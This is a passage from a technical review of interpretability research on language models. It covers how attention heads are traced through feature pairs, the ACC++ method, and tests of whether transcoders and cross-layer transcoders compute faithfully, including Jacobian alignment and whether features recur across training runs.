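Suppose the invented example also contained "Tom", a first name without a title. It would get the 2.0 for being a name and the same 1.6 from bias and error, for a score of 3.6. "Sally" scores 6.4 higher, so it gets $e^{6.4} \approx 600$ times the weight of "Tom". The pair for first names is second on the list for "Sally", but it doesn't affect the choice between the two names because it adds 2.0 to both scores.

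Negative terms at other tokens can also determine where a head attends. Luger and colleagues studied a head that reduces attention between places in the same group. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, when one of them is actually foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

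To see why, they compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the averages. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. The head thus lowers the attention scores of the four matching cities and leaves the foreign city's score almost unchanged. A list of pairs for the foreign city alone might show little, because the negative terms for the other four explain the result.

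Kamath and colleagues can compute these negative terms but have no automatic way to find the important ones. Luger and colleagues add that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" simply by scoring A higher. Looking at one pair of tokens at a time wouldn't reveal the rule.

Position is also missing from the case studies. If a text mentions several aunts, the model should usually prefer the nearest title when marking each name, but Kamath and colleagues did not determine how it does this. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. The same active features can therefore produce different attention scores depending on the distance between the tokens. Real heads combine many rotation speeds, but with a single rotation of 1 degree per token, a feature pair that contributes 6 to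 the score at distance zero would contribute $6\cos 60^\circ = 3$ at 60 tokens and −3 at 120.

### Other ways to trace attention

Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B apply the same idea to Lorsa heads. This solves the problem of choosing heads, because each Lorsa head is already a node in the graph with its own list of feature pairs. But Lorsa learns its own QK circuits, so the list explains why the Lorsa head attends to a token, and the original heads may have attended there for other reasons. Kamath and colleagues explain the attention scores of the original heads, which is one advantage of not replacing attention.

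Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid trained substitutes altogether. Their method, ACC++, needs only one run of the original model. It uses the fact that any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which pairs one direction on the query side with one on the key side:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad \text{score} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_q \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_k)$$

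ACC++ splits the residual stream into the contributions of the embedding and each earlier head and MLP, and treats the component of each contribution along each direction $u_k$ or $v_k$ as a possible signal. It ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight after softmax, then removes them, starting with the largest effect, until the weight falls below a threshold. It takes the removed signals as the explanation and repeats the process on the heads that wrote them.

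Because ACC++ measures the weight rather than the score, it accounts for part of the competition between tokens. In the example with "Sally" and "Tom", it would give a low rank to a signal that raises both scores by 2.0. The method also applies the rotary rotations to the token vectors first, so one matrix per head gives the correct score at any distance.

The test cases were small models and short tasks, including the task mentioned above of continuing a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. On such sentences, traces in Gemma 2 2B averaged 87 nodes and 215 edges, compared with 688 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. A language model then described each signal, and a judge model checked the descriptions. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fit strong examples better than random text. By this fairly lenient test, 63% of signals were interpretable in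 GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia 160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B.

The traces also show that similar outputs can come from different mechanisms. In GPT-2 Small, the same head copies the right name whether that name comes first or second in the opening pair. When it comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and the copying head attends to that mark. When it comes first, the head relies on vaguer signals about sentence structure.

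ACC++ traces stop at the MLPs, so they don't show what caused an MLP to write a signal that attracts attention. On the question about World War II, ACC++ might identify an MLP that marks 1945 as correct, but not how that MLP recognised the date. Transcoders could continue the trace from there, but they would add their own reconstruction error.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) also worked with the original heads in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, searching the joint space of queries and keys for a few interpretable dimensions. In language models, they found some dimensions for categories of meaning and others for binding, which is how a model keeps track of what belongs together. Ameisen and colleagues had suggested that the model might also use binding to link "B" with 1945.

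### Longer texts

All of these case studies use very short prompts. The Aunt Sally prompt has 12 words, with "Sally" six words before the end, and the French prompt has five. Most of the sentences Franco and colleagues studied are similarly short, while people use current models on documents of many thousands of tokens. Luger and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on heads that often attend over long distances.

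Longer texts take more computation to analyze. If 100 features are active on every token, each head has 10,000 feature pairs for each token it could attend to. At the last token, one head therefore has 120,000 pairs in a 12-token prompt and 100 million in a 10,000-token text.

Attention may also be more sensitive to error in longer texts. Suppose one token has the right content and all others have a score of zero. For the right token to get a weight of 0.9, its score must be about 4.6 among 12 tokens and 11.4 among 10,000. If a replacement layer reduces each of these scores by a fifth, the weight falls to 0.78 in the short text and 0.48 in the long one. Real scores are less uniform, but the example shows why good results on short prompts may not hold for long ones.

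Two studies of retrieval come closer to realistic use, though neither tests this. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) draws graphs for prompts that include passages from a search system. It replaces the MLPs with transcoders, freezes attention and adds up the attributions between each pair of tokens. The graphs can show how much a retrieved word influenced the answer, but not why the model attended to that word or did not attend to a better one.

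*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that store facts from earlier conversations and use them to answer later questions. It traces Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as they extract facts, update the store and answer from it. The test questions concern long chat histories, but a separate search system picks the five most relevant facts and puts them into a short prompt, so the model never searches the histories with its own attention.

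The researchers removed the ten transcoder features that recurred most in the graphs for answering, then removed random features for comparison. In the model with 4 billion parameters, removing the recurring features changed the probability of the model's own prediction by 0.37 more than removing random ones. In the smallest model, the difference was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Yet the smallest model answered 34% of the questions correctly, and the graphs included only correct cases, so the facts must have got from the prompt to the answer somehow. Many more than ten features may have carried them, or attention heads may have copied them directly, as heads did with part of the information about Michael Jordan's sport. Mao and colleagues limit their claim to the MLPs because their transcoders don't trace attention heads.

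## Whether the replacement computes the way the model does

Mao and colleagues removed features from the original model, which can show that those features matter, but mechanistic faithfulness depends on whether the replacement and the original respond alike to the same change. The interventions in the case studies, such as swapping Texas for California, each tested one mechanism on prompts that researchers had chosen. Broader tests are rarer, but Ameisen and colleagues tested whole attribution graphs, and Shabalin and Piotrowski compared individual transcoders with the MLPs they replace.

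### Removing every feature in turn

An attribution graph predicts how strongly each feature influences every later one through all the paths between them. Ameisen and colleagues checked these predictions on 20 prompts by removing each feature from the original model in turn and measuring how much the activations of later features changed. The predicted influence and the measured change had an average Spearman correlation of 0.72. This statistic compares how the two measures rank the pairs of features. It is 1 if the rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

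A feature's total influence on the output also predicted how much removing the feature changed the next-token probabilities. It predicted this better than the feature's direct edge to the output or its activation did, so the longer paths in a graph carry information about the original model.

The graph's predictions could still have large errors despite this correlation. Both measures use absolute values, so the correlation doesn't reflect whether one feature raises or lowers another. It would also be the same if every real effect were ten times smaller than predicted. As with the Dallas interventions, direct effects in the first few layers match the graph almost automatically. If a graph has feature A exciting B and B exciting C, removing A meaningfully tests only the effect on C.

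### Disturbing both models

In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and the local replacement model. They changed activations at single tokens, using random directions, the directions that features read, or the effects of altering an earlier feature. They consider the last method the closest to what happens on real text. In each model, they subtracted the normal activations from the changed ones to isolate the effect of the change.

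One layer later, the two reactions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If $c$ is the cosine and $r$ is the length of the replacement's reaction divided by that of the original's, the error is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc$$

With $c = 0.8$ and $r = 1$, this is exactly 0.4. The figures are therefore consistent with a reaction of the right size that points about 37 degrees away from the right direction. (A reaction 60% as long as the original's would give the same error.)

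The largest CLT for the 18-layer model reconstructs MLP outputs with an error of 11.5%. The two errors measure different things, but the gap suggests that a replacement can match the model's normal activations much better than it matches how the model responds to a change.

The disagreement grew over later layers. The direction of the reaction, measured by cosine similarity, gradually became less accurate, and its size could become badly wrong. Larger dictionaries were slightly less accurate in direction than smaller ones and had worse errors in size, even though larger CLTs have lower reconstruction error. Per-layer transcoders were about as accurate in direction as CLTs. Their error was lower after one layer, but in the largest versions it built up slightly faster over several layers.

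### The suspected role of frozen normalisation

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that much of the error in size comes from normalisation. The original model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's norm, but the local replacement model keeps that number frozen.

Suppose the stream has length 10, and a disturbance of length 10 is added at right angles to it. The stream's new length is $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$. If the original model divides by this new length, the disturbance has length 10/14.1 = 0.71 in the next layer's input. The replacement still divides by 10, so its disturbance has length 1, which is 41% too large. If the reaction became 41% too large at each of five layers, it would end up 5.7 times its correct length. With the cosine still at 0.8, the formula above would then give an error of about 24.

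A disturbance of length 1 at right angles to the stream would change the stream's length by only 0.5%. Frozen normalisation therefore matters most for strong interventions, and many of the case studies needed strong interventions to change an answer.

If the suspicion is right, part of the disagreement comes from how researchers make graphs linear, not from the features. Letting both models recompute the denominators would test this. The comparison is also lenient because the researchers froze attention in both models, so it can't detect errors in how a disturbance changes where heads attend.

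The interventions in the case studies could succeed despite these results because they required less precision. The researchers usually altered whole groups of features and checked whether others became stronger or weaker. They also tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. A graph can correctly predict that "Sacramento" will replace "Austin" even if most of the intermediate effect sizes in it are wrong. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. Their graphs predict effects reasonably well a few layers after a change and much less well many layers later.

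### The Copenhagen–Denmark chain

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also differ from the model in the order of its steps. In the Copenhagen analogy from the first section, the CLT replaced a chain of Copenhagen features with features at layer 1. Such a chain is useful because, in many models, the residual stream vector gets much longer from layer to layer, and normalisation then shrinks anything written earlier. If the "Copenhagen" component has length 5, it is half as long as a stream of length 10, but only an eighth as long once the stream has grown to 40. Later layers can keep the information readable by writing it again. A CLT feature that writes to all of these layers keeps the information without reproducing the repeated steps.

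In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and features for the city and the country then keep reinforcing each other. The CLT graph doesn't show this loop. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model has the loop, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

The loop may not be real, because the evidence for it comes from per-layer transcoders, which are also approximations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* suggests that the CLT is more likely to be wrong, since CLTs in its toy model replace chains of steps with direct connections. An intervention on the original model could settle the question. If the loop is real, weakening the information about Denmark in a middle layer should also weaken "Copenhagen" in later layers.

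### Features that copy neurons

Even a transcoder that serves only one layer may divide that layer's work differently than the MLP does. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by looking for neuron features, which are transcoder features that match a single neuron. Most of the features for sums in Llama were neuron features.

In a gated MLP, it isn't obvious which direction a neuron reads, because its activation depends on both the gate reading $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and the up reading $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$ of the input $x$. When the neuron is strongly active, $g$ is usually large and positive, and the activation is close to $g\,u$. Its response to a small change in $x$ then points along

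$$u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

If $g$ and $u$ have about the same magnitude, this direction is close to $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is positive and, up to its sign, to $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ when $u$ is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units. To count as a neuron feature, a feature's encoder must have a cosine above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test, with one of these directions, and its decoder must meet the same threshold with the same neuron's output direction.

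They examined 13 open-source transcoders. The table shows some of the results for a layer two thirds of the way through each model, with a cutoff of 0.6.

| Model | Neuron features as a share of the dictionary | Neuron features as a share of all activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.3% | 56.6% |
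| Llama 3.1 8B, larger transcoder | 16.2% | 59.2% |

The two columns differ so much because neuron features are active more than ten times as often as other features. Neuron features make up a larger share of the dictionary in the larger Gemma models because those models have more neurons to copy, while the dictionary stays at 262,000 features.

Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the feature nodes for all but one of the transcoders tested, and about 38% for the other. In the first third, they never made up more than 33%, and the share usually fell when the researchers kept only the most influential nodes. The lookups of two-word phrases such as "social security" come from tests on the first six layers, where transcoders resemble the neurons least and where it is hardest to tell whether a feature belongs to the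 model.

### Comparing responses to small changes

Comparing Jacobians, the tables of responses to small changes from Olah's toy model, gives a more direct test of whether a transcoder responds like its MLP. For a transcoder with a set $A$ of active features, the Jacobian is the sum

$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{i \in A} f_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\,\big(f_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}\big)^{\top}$$

Shabalin and Piotrowski compare this with the MLP's own table by treating each as one long list of numbers and taking the cosine:

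$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\sum_{j,k} J_{\text{MLP},jk}\; J_{\text{TC},jk}}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F\,\|J_{\text{TC}}\|_F}$$

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Google DeepMind's transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3. Its neuron features alone matched that score, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05. In the appendix, which covers more layers and models, the other features scored around 0.1, and higher in the last few layers. Neuron features also scored higher individually, so the result doesn't just reflect how often they are active.

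An alignment of 0.3 is less poor than it looks, because a transcoder with $k$ active features responds to at most $k$ independent directions of change and so can't reach 1. If $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the strengths of the MLP's responses in order of size (its singular values), the highest possible alignment is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

If an MLP responded equally strongly in 400 directions, 64 features could score at most $\sqrt{64/400} = 0.4$. But the transcoders scored lower than was possible. In the late layers of three Gemma 3 models, the same number of original neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders and came most of the way to the limit. This fits the earlier finding that neurons with a trained correction preserve predictions better than transcoders do.

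The 0.3 from the Jacobian comparison is also compatible with the cosine of 0.8 in the disturbance test. The Jacobian gives equal weight to every input direction, including many that hardly vary on real text. The disturbance test followed particular changes, and it used a different model and a different kind of transcoder.

### Training the same transcoder twice

If a feature reflects something in the model, retraining the transcoder from different random weights should produce it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features per token. They counted a feature as recurring if a single feature in the other run matched both its encoder and decoder vectors with cosine similarity above 0.7.

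| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Recurring neuron features | Neuron features as a share of those recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

At every dictionary size, about nine in ten neuron features recurred, whereas only about 1% of the other features did in the largest dictionary. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger little more than doubled the number of recurring features. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that 22,000 recurring features is close to the 20,480 units they get by counting each of the layer's neurons twice.

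That similarity is partly a coincidence, because fewer than half of the 22,000 are neuron features. The number of recurring features without a matching neuron rose from 2,200 in the smallest dictionary to 11,500 in the largest. Most of the growth in recurring features therefore came from those without a matching neuron, which the researchers suspect are artefacts.

Incomplete training may also hide some real features. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, the encoders of non-neuron features had a median cosine of 0.48 with their own random starting directions, compared with nearly zero for neuron features. Suppose two runs learn the same direction, but each encoder keeps a cosine of 0.48 with its own unrelated start. The cosine between the two encoders is then $1 - 0.48^2 \approx 0.77$, barely enough to count as a match. If each keeps a cosine of 0.6 with its start, the cosine between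 them is 0.64, and the feature counts as unstable even though both runs found it.

The results were very different for a transcoder trained with JumpReLU instead of TopK and with 262,000 features. About 67,000 of its features recurred, but it had only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 features recurred without matching any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for them. These features are the strongest evidence that the features that don't match neurons aren't all noise.

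However, a feature's recurrence across runs doesn't prove that the model uses it. The memorised feature in Olah's toy model would probably appear in every run, because the repeated data and the sparsity penalty produce it whatever the starting weights. Some of the 54,000 features could be stable for the same reason.

The starting weights can also change which features a transcoder learns without making it less accurate. Starting each encoder near a neuron's direction let training reach the same loss sooner. In a dictionary of 256,000 features, 92% of the encoders ended with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. Reconstruction error therefore can't determine which of these two very different dictionaries describes the model. The result doesn't show that neurons are the right units either, since many encoders may have stayed where they started.

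### Writing to later layers

Most of these results are for transcoders that serve one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined two open-source CLTs, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they measured how much of its writing goes to layers after the one it reads. If $d_m$ is the vector that a feature at layer $l$ writes to layer $m$, the share is

$$\frac{\sum_{m > l} \|d_m\|^2}{\sum_{m \ge l} \|d_m\|^2}$$

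A feature that writes equally strongly to its own layer and four later ones has a share of 0.8.

Features that wrote more to later layers tended to match neurons less well, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 across the layers shown. The share written to later layers was generally above 0.8 for features without a matching neuron, but late layers also had a separate group of neuron-like features with a share of about 0.5. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this, together with the Jacobian results, as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are not faithful to the model.

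The Copenhagen chain suggests a more favourable explanation. If a model repeats a computation in several layers, a single CLT feature may stand for neurons in all of them. That feature is less likely to match any one neuron in the first layer, even if it describes the repeated computation correctly. The correlation can't distinguish this useful merging from a shortcut that skips a real step, but interventions on the intermediate layers could.

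### Artefacts or structure spread over many neurons?

Features without a matching neuron might represent patterns that the MLP spreads over several neurons. The low Jacobian scores count against this, because a feature that combines neurons can still score well. Suppose four neurons have perpendicular directions and respond equally strongly, and a feature's encoder and decoder are equal mixtures of theirs. The encoder and decoder each have a cosine of ½ with each neuron, so each neuron contributes ½ × ½ = ¼ to the match. The four contributions add up to 1, the same as for a feature that copies one neuron exactly.

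But the Jacobian describes only very small changes. Consider two neurons that together compute

$$\text{ReLU}(x-2) - \text{ReLU}(x-3)$$

At $x = 5$ the output is 1, and changing $x$ slightly leaves it at 1, so the Jacobian is zero. But removing $x$ changes the output to 0. A transcoder feature that correctly links this output to $x$ would therefore get no credit in the Jacobian test. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they tested only this local faithfulness, not how the layers respond to interventions.

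Comparing weights can also miss a computation that several units share. The researchers trained ordinary gated MLPs to imitate one in Gemma 3 4B, so the student and teacher were the same kind of network. When the student was as wide as the teacher, only 73% of the teacher's neurons had a matching unit in the student, although it could in principle have copied them all. When the student was a quarter as wide, about 9% had a match, even with a more lenient cutoff for what counted as one. Another 7% had no match, but the student's output still distinguished the tokens on which those neurons were most active.

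For example, one of the teacher's neurons responds to an opening bracket before an aside. No neuron in the narrower student matches it, but the student's neurons for dashes, commas and digits combine to push the output in the right direction. But the measure behind the 7% is imprecise. The student's neurons could predict 62% of the variance in these unmatched neurons' activations, but also 53% for neurons that the student supposedly failed to represent.

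The transcoder features for the word "red", from the section on factual recall, are a real example. Combining the output directions of four neurons reproduces one feature's decoder with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron. For another feature, the figures are 0.78 and 0.58. Both of these features have an identifiable basis in the MLP, although neither counts as a neuron feature. It is unclear how many other features are like them.

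The main tests also used different kinds of transcoder. The Jacobian results come from JumpReLU transcoders, while the table of recurring features covers TopK transcoders, which produce far fewer stable features without a matching neuron. One could test whether the 54,000 unexplained features are artefacts by measuring their Jacobian alignment separately, then removing them from the model's computation and checking whether its predictions change as the transcoder implies.

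Shabalin and Piotrowski list further limits. They studied base models (not trained as chat assistants) of 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly on English text, and considered only each neuron's strongest activations. The number of neuron features also depends on the type of transcoder and on the cutoff. Their main results don't cover models that split each MLP into many small blocks, as Gemma 4 26B-A4B and many other current open models do. The researchers ran only preliminary tests on such models.
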